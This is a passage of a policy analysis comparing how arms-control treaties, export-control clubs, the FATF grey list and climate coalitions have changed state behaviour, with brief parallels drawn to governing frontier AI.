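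The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans possession as well as use. A nuclear-armed state may join first and then dismantle its weapons on a timetable, but the treaty leaves the parties to choose who will verify the dismantling. By late 2025 it had 74 parties. None of the nine nuclear-armed states had joined, and nearly all of them were modernising their arsenals.

### What the landmine treaty changed

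The best evidence that the landmine treaty changed behaviour is the weapons its parties destroyed. Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual report by the campaign's researchers, found that 94 states had finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines. The parties to the cluster munitions treaty had destroyed all their declared stocks, about 1.5 million munitions, by the end of 2023. Campaigners compiled these figures largely from government reports, but governments have little reason to falsely claim to have destroyed weapons they may later need.

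Production fell too. More than 50 countries made antipersonnel mines before the ban. Landmine Monitor listed 12 in 2025, and only four of those appeared to be actively producing or developing them: India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea.

Casualty figures are harder to interpret. Earlier editions of the Monitor put them at about 25 a day in 1999 and nine a day in 2013. The 2026 edition counted 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, or about 19 a day. That is 10 percent more than in 2024 and the highest figure since 2020, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), a summary by the Mines Advisory Group, a British demining charity. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reported that at least 1,955 of the 6,929 died.

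These totals include casualties from unexploded bombs and home-made mines, and they follow wars more closely than they follow treaty membership. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) lists 1,891 casualties in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria in 2025. Together these make up half the world total, and neither country is a party to the treaty. In Syria, many of the victims were civilians returning home after the fall of the Assad government. The end of several wars also contributed to the earlier decline, so it would be wrong to credit the treaty with all of that decline or blame it for all of the later rise.

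Mine clearance is slow. In 2014 the parties set themselves the goal of clearing all mined land by 2025. Landmine Monitor found that only five finished between then and 2025, and that 26 of the 32 countries with current deadlines had been clearing mines for 20 years or more. A government can destroy stockpiled mines once it orders and funds the work, but finding mines in fields takes years, and many of the countries that have them are poor.

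Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that the United States, though outside the Mine Ban Treaty, did not produce new antipersonnel mines, used them only in one isolated incident in Afghanistan in 2002, transferred none until late 2024, and became the largest funder of humanitarian demining. This record fits well with Adam Bower's argument in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), a study of the landmine treaty and the International Criminal Court, that a treaty can change what counts as acceptable conduct even for powerful states that reject it.

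American restraint on landmines doesn't prove that the Ottawa treaty influenced the United States, though. The American moratorium on exporting mines dates from 1992, before the Ottawa process began. The United States also fought most of its wars after 1997 against enemies who were unlikely to overrun its positions, and that risk is when an army most wants mines. American policy also changed with the president. Barack Obama limited the use of mines to Korea in 2014, Donald Trump lifted that limit in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022.

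Biden then approved two transfers to Ukraine in November and December 2024, which his administration called a "limited exception". The phrase mildly supports Bower, because a government that saw nothing wrong with the weapon would not need to call its transfer an exception. But Abramson reports that on 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded the 2022 policy, allowing American forces to use mines in any region and commanders to decide where to lay self-deactivating types.

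### Why stigma reached some holdouts and not others

*Stigma* is disapproval strong enough to embarrass a government seen with a weapon or to cause it practical problems. For example, once most of NATO had joined the landmine treaty, an American commander who laid mines in a joint operation would have caused legal trouble for America's allies. Stigma therefore works best on a government that needs cooperation from those who disapprove, and the United States needed that cooperation much more than Russia or Myanmar did.

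It also works best when giving up the weapon sacrifices little military advantage. Armies can replace antipersonnel mines, at least partly, with anti-vehicle mines, sensors, artillery or explosives that a soldier sets off. A 1996 Red Cross study of 26 past conflicts found little sign that mines had decided any of them. Nuclear-armed governments believe that their weapons prevent invasion and have no substitute for them, so the modest shame that can outweigh a marginal military benefit is not enough to make them disarm.

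The two weapons also differ in how people see the harm. Landmines injured thousands of people every year, many of them children, and campaigners could bring survivors to the negotiations. Nuclear-armed states say they keep their weapons so that they never have to fire them. Strong disapproval of nuclear *use* long predates the 2017 treaty, which tries to extend it to *possession*. That is difficult because the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the five permanent members of the UN Security Council as nuclear-weapon states.

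Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, compares such campaigns and finds that they need resources, partners in government, a way to reframe the issue, and high uncertainty about policy. The nuclear campaign had the reframing and plenty of partners, but it probably lacked the uncertainty. In the 1990s many defence ministries had not thought hard about whether mines were worth keeping, while nuclear-armed states have had settled doctrines for decades.

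Supporters of the nuclear treaty reply that stigma takes time and begins with allies and investors. They can point to a paper the United States sent to NATO members in October 2016. In it, the United States urged them to vote against the negotiations and warned that a ban could make nuclear cooperation within the alliance harder. Washington evidently thought the treaty could do some damage. It has done little so far, because almost every government whose participation could cause that damage stayed out.

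Frontier AI looks more like nuclear weapons than landmines in these respects. Governments expect large military and economic benefits from it, and the states that host its developers have no substitute in mind. But campaigners have one advantage that they lack with nuclear weapons, because AI companies sell to the public and to foreign governments, and disapproval could drive those customers away.

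### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

No party left the landmine treaty in its first 26 years. Lithuania set a precedent for withdrawal when it became the first state to leave the cluster munitions treaty. Its parliament voted to leave in July 2024, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. Lithuania had no cluster munitions, so the immediate effect was mainly to signal that it would not rule out a weapon that Russia was using in Ukraine.

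Twelve days later the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the landmine treaty as well. They wrote that threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had "significantly increased" and that they wanted to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice". Liang (2025) notes in *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* that the recommendation followed American suggestions that the United States might attach conditions to its promise to defend its allies. Finland's government announced in April that it also aimed to leave the treaty.

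The three Baltic states left the landmine treaty on 27 December 2025. Finland was due to follow on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February, according to MAG. Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, called Putin's Russia the "greatest long-term existential threat to Europe" and argued that Lithuania needed every available means of defence, as The Brussels Times' *Estonia and Lithuania withdraw from landmine treaty* reported. The military argument is that these countries have long borders and small armies, and mines could slow an invasion until allies arrive. Russia is not a party to the treaty and would face no matching restriction.

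Defenders of the treaty mostly accept that the fear is legitimate but dispute the remedy. The landmine campaign told the parties in June 2025 that mines would not solve the problem and would bring long-term insecurity to the withdrawing countries' own people (ICBL, 2025). Defensive minefields lie on the defender's own farmland and forest. INEW's *Statement on Proposed Mine Ban Treaty Withdrawal from Humanitarian Disarmament Campaigns* adds that mines have limited military utility and that leaving the treaty would threaten decades of progress on disarmament.

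The main question is how useful mines are against a large conventional invasion. The campaign's evidence that they have limited military use came largely from earlier wars. Dense Russian minefields did much to slow Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive, although they also contained anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty permits, and Russian artillery and drones covered them. That experience makes the withdrawing governments' case stronger than it would have been in 1997, but it doesn't show whether antipersonnel mines add enough to justify the harm they cause. Norway, which also borders Russia and launched the September 2026 call on frontier AI together with Finland, decided to remain a party to the treaty.

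The withdrawals are already changing what armies buy. Finland began preparations as soon as its exit took effect in January. The Finnish Defence Forces want a million mines from domestic manufacturers, with production starting in 2028 and a budget of about €100 million, and the headline of Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026) calls this a start. Poland also plans to manufacture mines, and Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that the two countries plan to produce millions. LRT's *Lithuania formally withdraws from Ottawa Convention* (2025) reports that Lithuania's defence ministry intended to begin talks on buying or making mines once it was free to do so.

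Ukraine's position is different because it is already at war. A party can leave the treaty on six months' notice, but its withdrawal cannot take effect while it is in an armed conflict. In July 2025 Ukraine therefore declared that it was suspending the treaty, arguing that Russia was not bound by it and was mining Ukrainian territory on a huge scale. The treaty has no provision for suspension. Ukraine was in effect claiming the wartime exit that the United States had asked for at Oslo in 1997 and the other negotiators had refused.

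At their meeting in Geneva in December 2025, which Ukraine did not attend, the other parties rejected the suspension but imposed no penalty. They expressed "regret" over the five withdrawals. Abramson reports that New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, objected that this was too weak. The 2026 Monitor found that Ukraine had been using antipersonnel mines.

The exits had not spread by late 2026. Membership fell from 166 to 161 and then rose to 162 when Lebanon joined.

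### Cost, survival, visibility and outsiders

Many members of the landmine and cluster munitions treaties changed their behaviour at some sacrifice to themselves. The promise was easy to keep for parties that never had mines, but Finland destroyed about a million after joining in 2012. Poland gave up a stock of about the same size, most of it after signing in 1997 but before ratifying in 2012. Finland's plan to spend €100 million on replacements is unusually good evidence that its promise involved a sacrifice, since it shows roughly what the country would have kept without the treaty. The nuclear treaty required much less of its members, because none of them had nuclear weapons when they joined.

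The landmine treaty survived changes of government in well over a hundred countries, but its record in security shocks is mixed. Of the six NATO members with a land border with Russia, only Norway stayed in the treaty. Armed groups also used mines in ten member countries, including Colombia, Mali and Nigeria, but Landmine Monitor did not report that any of those governments had resumed using them. The treaty was tested there during real wars, though the test was easier than the one Finland faced, because mines are less useful for hunting insurgents than for stopping an invading army.

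The treaty's legal force slowed the exits but did not prevent them. The five governments had to give six months' notice and defend their decision in public and in parliament, where they won easily. Ukraine could not lawfully leave, but it used mines anyway. If the commitment had been an informal promise, the five could have left faster and more quietly, but probably no more countries would have left.

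Breaches of the landmine treaty are fairly easy to detect, even though it has no inspectorate. Parties report every year on their stocks and minefields, and the campaign's researchers compare those reports with evidence from deminers, hospitals and journalists. This is how other governments know that Greece missed its deadline for destroying stocks in 2008, and Ukraine in 2010. But the evidence doesn't always show who is responsible. Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new mines along their border in 2025, Cambodia denied it, and the 2026 Monitor could confirm that someone had laid mines there but not who. The method works as well as it does because mines are physical objects that stay where soldiers put them and injure people who can be counted.

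States outside the landmine ban came to follow it for about a quarter of a century, and states outside the cluster munitions ban did so to a smaller extent. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016, after sales had fallen and many investors had begun to exclude companies that made them. The US government still sent cluster munitions to Ukraine from 2023. It also dropped its restraint on landmines when Ukraine needed them badly, only two years after the same president had tightened the landmine policy. No nuclear-armed state has changed its arsenal because of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

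## Clubs that turn informal rules into national law

The coalitions behind the landmine and nuclear bans did not include the states with the most weapons. A coalition can instead start with a few governments that dominate the supply of a technology or control access to a market. They agree on guidelines without signing a treaty, and each writes the guidelines into its own law. Other governments adapt because they want to buy the technology or use the market.

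The guidelines do not legally bind governments, but the national laws that implement them bind companies. A German firm that exports a controlled machine tool without a licence breaks German law, even though the group that listed the tool is informal. A new government inherits both the law and the officials who run the licensing system, so abandoning the promise takes some effort. In the European Union, a single regulation combines the lists of four informal export control groups and applies directly in all 27 member countries.

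According to Salazar (2024), all four groups have guidelines, control lists and a system for exchanging information, and they take every decision by consensus. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is the oldest. The others cover missiles, chemical and biological materials, and conventional arms.

### Nuclear suppliers

In May 1974 India tested what it called a peaceful nuclear explosive. Canada had supplied the reactor that produced the plutonium, and the United States had supplied the reactor's heavy water. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty already required exporters to attach *safeguards*, meaning inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency, to nuclear material and equipment they sold to countries without nuclear weapons. But the treaty did not cover technology such as reactor designs, and France, a major exporter, had refused to sign it.

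Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, chose a discreet meeting of the most advanced nuclear exporters over a large public conference, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany founded the group. France was the hardest to persuade. Its diplomats feared that other countries would see the group as a cartel and that the other suppliers in it would gang up on France. Japan and West Germany were unlikely to join without France, so Kissinger promised that the group would decide everything by consensus.

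That promise weakened the rules. Canada wanted *full-scope safeguards*, which cover all of a buyer's nuclear facilities and not only the imported ones, but France objected and the group left them out. The concession was probably still worth making, because a single supplier outside an export agreement can sell whatever the others refuse to, whereas a ban on landmines can work reasonably well even if one large army stays out.

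The group approved its guidelines in autumn 1975. Members promised "restraint" in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can produce the material for a bomb, and agreed to consult each other on sensitive sales. They also adopted a *trigger list* of items whose export requires safeguards. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* adds that the guidelines restrict buyers' ability to pass the items on. George Vest, an American official who helped set up the group, thought the guidelines closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing a weapon on its own.

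The International Atomic Energy Agency published the guidelines in 1978. The group stopped meeting that year because its members could not agree on what to do next, and it met again only in 1991, after the Gulf War had exposed the extent of Iraq's nuclear programme. Members continued to use the guidelines as a reference for their export policies while the group was not meeting, but nobody updated the list. Pakistan spent those years buying unlisted parts for its enrichment plant from European companies, while American diplomats tried to stop the sales one at a time. In 1992 the group adopted full-scope safeguards and a second list for *dual-use* goods, which have both civilian and nuclear uses.

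The group now has 48 participating governments, and each decides its own export licences. When one refuses a sale, it tells the others so that they can refuse it too, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls the "no undercut" policy. The policy addresses a prisoner's dilemma, because a supplier that turns down an order loses money and achieves nothing if a rival fills it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* explains that new members need the consent of every existing member and must accept both sets of guidelines in full.

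The lists are very specific. In 2025 members narrowed the range of outlet temperatures in the entry for turboexpanders, which are machines that cool gas, and added helium to it, according to slides that the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) presented in New York. Many states outside the group have aligned their export controls with its guidelines, its chair reported in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). A 2004 UN Security Council resolution requires every state to have export controls, so these states needed controls of some kind, and the group supplied a ready-made list.

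Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, which have chaired the group since 2022, were once targets of the controls. All three ran secret nuclear programmes in the 1970s and 1980s, and South Africa built six bombs. They gave up those programmes mainly for domestic and regional reasons.

### The exemption for India

In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its requirement for full-scope safeguards. India had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its 1974 nuclear test had led to the group's creation. The United States wanted a closer partnership with India and a share of its reactor market. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to resist, and gave way after intense American lobbying.

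In return, India agreed to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, put the civilian ones under safeguards and continue its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests. Supporters argued that inspectors would see more of India's programme than before, and that India had a good record of not passing on nuclear technology. Critics objected that India would receive a benefit that other countries had earned by renouncing nuclear weapons. China went on to build more reactors in Pakistan, which also lacks full-scope safeguards, and argued that an older contract covered them. The National Security Archive writes that the exception still "haunts the nonproliferation regime".

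The critics were largely right about the precedent. The need for consensus should have protected the rule, but small countries found it hard to hold out against the United States. The rule still survived for other buyers, and China has since used its veto to keep India from joining the group.

### Missiles

The G7 countries founded a similar club, the Missile Technology Control Regime, in 1987. Members are supposed to refuse almost all exports of complete missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and they review exports of less sensitive items case by case.

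The Missile Technology Control Regime made some missile programmes slower and more expensive. Argentina, for example, abandoned its Condor II missile under American pressure in the early 1990s and joined the regime in 1993. But North Korea, which never joined, sold missiles to several countries, and China promised to follow parts of the regime's guidelines while staying outside it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2022) found that missiles and missile technology had spread and that new ways of acquiring them had emerged.

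Members have also loosened the rules for themselves. In 2020 the United States failed to get agreement on easier exports of large drones, so it reinterpreted the guidelines on its own. The text stayed the same, and no other member had a legal remedy.

### Intercepting shipments

In December 2002 Spanish marines boarded the *So San*, a ship carrying 15 North Korean Scud missiles to Yemen. The United States had no legal basis for seizing the cargo and had to let the ship continue. In May 2003 President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative, and that September its 11 founding members published a Statement of Interdiction Principles.

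Governments that endorse the statement commit to stopping shipments of weapons of mass destruction, missiles and related materials to or from states and groups of concern. They also commit to sharing information quickly, strengthening their own laws and seriously considering letting others board ships that fly their flag. These commitments apply only as far as national and international law already allows, so the statement would not have settled the *So San* case.

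The United States filled part of that gap by signing binding ship-boarding agreements with 11 countries, including Liberia and Panama, which register a large share of the world's merchant ships. Under the Liberian agreement, American forces that suspect a ship may ask Liberia for permission to board it, and may board if Liberia does not reply within two hours. The initiative therefore depends on ordinary treaties for some of its most useful powers.

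More than 100 governments have endorsed the principles. Russia did so in 2004, but China and India have stayed out. The dispute is about whether these endorsements led to more interceptions. The best-known case is the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship that carried centrifuge parts towards Libya in October 2003. German and Italian authorities diverted it to an Italian port, and Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme two months later. American officials repeatedly credited the initiative, but John Wolf, then the State Department's senior official for nonproliferation, later said the operation was separate from it.

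In 2005 Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, said that the United States and its partners had cooperated on 11 successful efforts in nine months. Governments kept most of the details secret, so outsiders could not check how many of these would have happened anyway. Intelligence agencies had stopped weapons shipments before 2003, and from 2006 UN sanctions gave governments new legal grounds to search North Korean cargo. The initiative probably made some operations faster, because officials who train together know whom to call, but the public evidence does not show that it increased the number of successful efforts.

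### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to combat the laundering of drug money. It has a small secretariat in Paris, which makes it slightly more formal than the other clubs, but it is not based on a treaty and its recommendations are not legally binding. Its members are 37 countries and two regional organisations, and more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards, according to Just Security, an American law and policy forum.

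Under the recommendations, governments should, among other things, pass laws that criminalize money laundering and terrorist financing and require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. FATF then checks the laws by peer review. Experts from other governments study a country's laws, visit the country and rate it on each recommendation, from compliant to non-compliant. FATF's members discuss the experts' report before publishing it.

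Early on, FATF relied almost entirely on these reviews, though it occasionally threatened to expel members such as Austria and Turkey. In 2000 it began naming uncooperative countries, most of them outside the organisation. It listed 24 in about two years, but the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund criticised the practice and FATF dropped it in 2006. The present system dates from February 2010. A country with enough failing ratings becomes eligible for listing and gets time to improve. If it improves too slowly, FATF names it publicly. Most listed countries go on the *grey list*, for those that have agreed to a reform plan. FATF calls for countermeasures, its harshest treatment, only against Iran and North Korea.

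The grey list imposes no sanctions, but banks use it to identify risky customers, as the political scientist Julia Morse explained in a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center. They want a simple way to do this because regulators fine them heavily for handling dirty money (Standard Chartered paid $1.1 billion for money laundering and sanctions breaches). Banks may delay payments to a listed country, charge more for them or stop doing business there. Local banks then press their government to pass the laws that will get the country off the list.

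### What listing achieved

Laws against terrorist financing spread quickly after 2010. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019, *International Organization*) counts about 20 countries with strong laws in 2009 and more than 100 in 2015, and attributes much of the increase to the lists.

Morse used survival analysis to study how quickly countries criminalised terrorist financing to FATF's standard. Medical researchers use the same method to compare how long patients live under different treatments. At each point in time, the model compares the rates at which listed and unlisted countries that still lacked such a law were adopting one. It controls for other possible causes of adoption, such as a country's alliance with the United States, its administrative capacity and how many other countries had already acted.

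In one version of the model in Morse's appendix, which covered 137 countries and 74 new laws, countries listed by FATF adopted the laws at about nine times the rate of unlisted ones. Most other versions gave ratios between about six and ten. Morse also controlled for whether a country's ratings had made it eligible for listing. Eligibility alone made almost no difference, which suggests that countries responded more to the public listing than to the bad review. After five years, nearly all listed countries had a strong law, compared with about a quarter of unlisted ones. Germany and Brazil, which FATF never listed, were slower to adopt one than many listed countries.

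These are very large effects for a non-binding recommendation. The ratio may be somewhat inflated, because FATF listed countries partly for lacking these laws and made the laws a condition of removal. Listed countries also received a detailed plan and considerable official attention, which could have helped them pass the laws even without a threat. But 46 of the 57 countries FATF listed between February 2010 and June 2016 had left the list by the end of that period, nearly all after significant reforms, so governments clearly took being listed seriously.

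Researchers disagree about why. Morse attributes the laws to market pressure on listed countries. Countries whose banks did more business abroad passed the laws faster, as one would expect if governments feared losing that business. In one set of estimates, listing also reduced cross-border liabilities, roughly what a country's banks owe to foreigners, by about 25 percent (a fall of 0.287 in their logarithm). When Morse reran the analysis as if the 2010–2012 listings had happened in 2006–2008, the effect was not significant, which suggests that listed countries had not been losing foreign money before they were listed.

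Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don’t work the way you think they do*, reran the main banking analysis and found that it included only 10 of the 47 listed countries, because the statistical software dropped countries that lacked data on any of the control variables. When Case-Ruchala and Nance removed the control variables to include all 47, the effect disappeared. They also found no effect on foreign portfolio investment.

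Their test also has a weakness, because a comparison without controls can hide a real effect. They showed that the controls made little difference among the original 10 countries, but that may not be true of the other 37. *Do Warnings Change Behavior*, a study from the Inter-American Development Bank, found that grey-listing reduced inflows by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, and that inflows recovered only partly after a country left the list. The financial harm is probably real but smaller and less consistent than Morse's estimates imply.

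The disagreement matters less for whether governments pass the laws, because a finance minister who expects foreign banks to leave has a reason to act even if the banks would have stayed. But the threat could weaken if governments learned that the penalty was small.

### Laws on paper and laws misused

A government can leave the list by passing a law and then do little to apply it. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi 2024) reports that 96 percent of states comply or largely comply with the recommendation to criminalise money laundering. Yet in field experiments, banks often failed to screen customers as the law requires, and banks in wealthy countries were among the worst. One leak showed that HSBC's Swiss bankers had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities.

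FATF has responded by also rating how well countries' laws work, which is much harder to judge than whether a law exists. Terrorist attacks become rarer and less deadly after countries adopt strong laws, as Morse noted in the UCLA Burkle Center talk, but those countries may also be taking other precautions. There is no good measure of how much money laundering takes place, so nobody can say with confidence how far three decades of rules have reduced it.

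Some governments have used the rules against their critics. In 2020 Serbia's anti-money-laundering office asked banks for the financial records of dozens of journalists and civil-society groups. ECNL (2026), a European centre for non-profit law, has collected accounts of foreign-agent laws and cross-border repression from civil-society groups in the Balkans, Central Europe, Central Asia and other regions. Under FATF's own standard, measures to protect non-profits from terrorist financing should be proportionate, and reviewers have recently marked down governments that misused them. Peer review can therefore help correct the problem, but usually years after a group has lost its bank account.

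The system also puts much of its burden on countries with little say in the rules. FATF has listed 87 countries over the years, and only three of those on the list in 2025 were in the Global North, according to Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags*. At least eighteen US allies have been listed, as Zerden (2022) notes in a review of Morse's book, so the lists do not simply punish America's opponents. But when banks withdraw from a small, poor country, people who have done nothing wrong can find it hard to receive money from relatives abroad. Vanuatu and Nauru at times had no foreign bank willing to serve them.

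### Russia inside the clubs

Russia belongs to three of the four export control groups, and its invasion of Ukraine in 2022 tested whether they could function with a hostile member that holds a veto. The nuclear group has coped best, holding its annual meetings and updating its lists in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Russia is a leading exporter of reactors and benefits from orderly rules for selling them. *Russia and the Global Nuclear Order* (Grajewski, 2024) finds that, contrary to expectations, Russia has strengthened its role in nuclear bodies since the invasion, while disputing Western interpretations of their rules.

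Members of the missile regime have found it harder to agree, partly because Ukraine is also a member. Agreement has been hardest in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use technology. Its 42 members include Russia, which has vetoed several additions to the control list. In late 2024 the United States and its allies were considering a "Wassenaar minus one" that would exclude Russia, according to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024). SIPRI reports in its 2026 yearbook that a growing number of states, along with the European Union, have adopted the blocked controls themselves.

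This workaround is possible because the rules take effect through national law. Members can still act together after consensus fails, and exporters in those countries face the same restrictions they would have faced without the veto. But governments that used to copy the official list now have several lists to choose from, and Russia has no commitment to any of the additions.

FATF took a firmer line and suspended Russia in February 2023, the first time it had suspended a member. Russia still belongs to FATF's regional body for Eurasia and remains committed to FATF standards. Ukraine also asked FATF to blacklist Russia, but by late 2025 the members had not agreed. China and India are both members, and a list based on technical ratings would lose some credibility if governments used it to punish an invasion.

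### What the clubs changed

The nuclear group and FATF required much more of their members than the Proliferation Security Initiative did. Members of the nuclear group gave up profitable sales. France announced in 1976 that it would stop exporting reprocessing plants, and West Germany followed in 1977, although American pressure outside the group strongly influenced both decisions. FATF's members imposed large costs on their own banks. In the United States and Canada alone, financial institutions have spent an estimated $31–32 billion on compliance.

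The nuclear guidelines have lasted for half a century, through the end of the Soviet Union and a 13-year break in meetings. FATF's standards have survived many changes of government in nearly every member country. National law partly explains this, as do the routines that officials and companies have built around the rules. The rules are weakest when a powerful member wants an exception, as the United States did for India and for its own drones.

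Outsiders can see compliance most clearly in FATF, whose reviewers visit each country and publish ratings, and least clearly in the interdiction initiative. The export control lists are public, but governments keep most licensing decisions confidential, so other countries may learn of a bad sale only from intelligence or after a weapons test.

FATF has also had the most influence on outsiders. Most of the roughly 200 jurisdictions that committed to its definition of terrorist financing have written it into national law, according to Zarate and Watson. The nuclear group's guidelines have spread too, but more slowly, and determined buyers such as Pakistan and North Korea found ways around the suppliers. A club's influence lasts only as long as outsiders need what it controls. In frontier AI, the closest equivalent is the supply of advanced chips, which the United States has tried to control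 through export rules and Pax Silica, a coalition on AI supply chains. A trigger list suits chips much better than published models, because anyone can copy a published model's files.

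## Public pledges in climate diplomacy

Nuclear suppliers can refuse to sell a reactor, and banks can refuse payments from a listed country. Most climate coalitions have nothing comparable to withhold, so they depend much more on publicity. Some bargain together to change the text of an agreement that nearly every state will join, as the High Ambition Coalition did in Paris in 2015. Others make separate pledges, as members of the Powering Past Coal Alliance and the Global Methane Pledge do.

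### The High Ambition Coalition

UN climate conferences decide by consensus, and in Copenhagen in 2009 they failed to agree on a treaty. In *The High Ambition Coalition*, Farhana Yamin traces the coalition's origins to that failure. Yamin advised the Marshall Islands, whose foreign minister, Tony de Brum, spent the months before the 2015 conference bringing ministers from rich and poor countries together in small private meetings. The Marshall Islands' share of world emissions rounds to 0.00 percent, as the reporter Ed King noted from Paris, so de Brum had no emissions cuts to trade. But he could help the United States and the European Union win allies among the countries most at risk from climate change, which made it harder for others to dismiss a demand for stronger terms as a rich-country plan.

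Halfway through the conference, on 6 December, ministers and envoys from the Marshall Islands, Tuvalu, Norway, Angola, Mexico, Colombia, the EU, the United States and others met for dinner at a Paris restaurant. Climate Home News reported that they feared a weak deal. They went public with their coalition two days later, and by the end of the week it included more than 100 countries, including Brazil but not China or India.

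Under the Paris Agreement, adopted on 12 December, each country sets its own emissions target. The High Ambition Coalition says it helped to secure the commitment to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C as well as keep it well below 2°C, the goal of net zero emissions in the second half of the century, and the agreement to submit new targets every five years. The five-year cycle was important because the first round of targets pointed to about 3°C of warming, according to Climate Analytics (2015).

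Accounts differ on how much of this the coalition caused. Tubiana (2017), France's climate envoy during the talks, credits it with pushing the agreement "past the finish line". An essay in Inside Story mainly credits scientists and civil society, who in its account had worked out the terms of the deal and pressed governments to accept them. It is also unclear who created the coalition, since the EU's climate commissioner called it a "masterplan" from Brussels while others credited de Brum. Most of the favourable accounts come from people who took part.

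The case that the coalition mattered is strongest on the 1.5°C goal. In DW's *Where we stand five years after the Paris Agreement*, a representative of vulnerable countries recalled that many developed countries at first resisted the goal. Several then joined the coalition, which demanded it. The case is weaker on the five-year cycle and on nationally chosen targets, which had wide support before the dinner. The United States and China had also jointly announced their targets in 2014, which made a deal among all states much more likely.

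The 1.5°C wording had more influence than its cautious phrasing suggested. The Paris conference asked the UN's climate science panel to study the goal, and the panel reported in 2018 that meeting it would require carbon dioxide emissions to reach net zero around 2050. Many governments then adopted that date. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that 1.5°C was the parties' primary temperature goal, relying in part on treaty wording that the coalition had helped to secure despite having no legal status. But the Paris text did not oblige the coalition's members to cut emissions more than other countries.

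The High Ambition Coalition still issues ministerial statements, such as *UNGA80* in 2025. Its method works only if reluctant governments eventually give way, and in November 2026 they did not. At the UN climate conference in Antalya, Türkiye, the EU threatened to walk out unless the main decision mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. Many developing countries refused, and the conference ended without an overarching agreement (Das 2026, *COP31 ends with no major deal*). Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, but they write for an advocacy network that generally supports developing countries' positions.

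### The coal alliance

Canada and the United Kingdom launched the Powering Past Coal Alliance in November 2017. Its government members promise to build no new unabated coal power stations (those that do not capture their carbon dioxide) and to close existing ones. The deadline is 2030 for members of the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 2040 for everyone else.

The Powering Past Coal Alliance had 65 national governments as members by June 2026. Their countries produce only 11 percent of the world's coal power, according to *Powering Past Coal Alliance* (Hoppe and Scheewel, 2026), an assessment for the NewClimate Institute, a German research organisation. China and India, the two largest coal users, have not joined and have no plans to phase out coal.

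Jewell, Vinichenko and colleagues (2019) asked how much the early members had given up in *Prospects for powering past coal*. The alliance then had 30 national and 22 subnational members, with 4.4 percent of the world's coal capacity. Twenty-four of the 52 had no coal plants. For the rest, the researchers compared the age each plant would reach by its pledged closing date with the age at which plants in that country normally closed. They counted a pledge as avoiding emissions only if it closed a plant earlier than normal.

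Britain's remaining coal plants would have been 53 years old on average at their pledged closure in 2025, while the country's coal plants had typically closed at 44, so the UK was promising very little by this measure. The Netherlands was promising a lot, because its fleet included three plants that opened in 2015 and would close at an average age of 21.

Together, the early closures would avoid an estimated 1.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2019 and 2050, or roughly two weeks of current global emissions. The world's existing coal plants would emit about 150 times as much over their remaining lives. The estimate varies from 0.1 to 4.5 billion tonnes under the widest range of assumptions about how long the plants would otherwise have run. It would fall by half if gas replaced the coal, but the avoided emissions are small under all of these assumptions.

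### Cheap promises and the selection problem

Jewell and colleagues also compared members and non-members among the 69 countries that got at least 1 percent of their electricity from coal. The best predictors of membership were a low share of coal in the electricity supply and a high score for transparent government free of corruption. Members were also richer and had older coal plants, with a median age of 33 years, compared with 14 in India and 12 in China. The researchers concluded that countries join when the "entrance fee" is affordable, and that the benefits of membership matter less.

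Hoppe and Scheewel found that members of the alliance have, on average, reduced coal's share of their electricity faster than non-members. But a country with old plants and slow growth in demand would probably have done so without joining, which makes it hard to tell what the alliance has achieved. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the pledge from the reasons for making it. Voluntary safety pledges by AI companies are hard to evaluate for the same reason. A fair test would compare members with similar countries that stayed out, but there are few of those.

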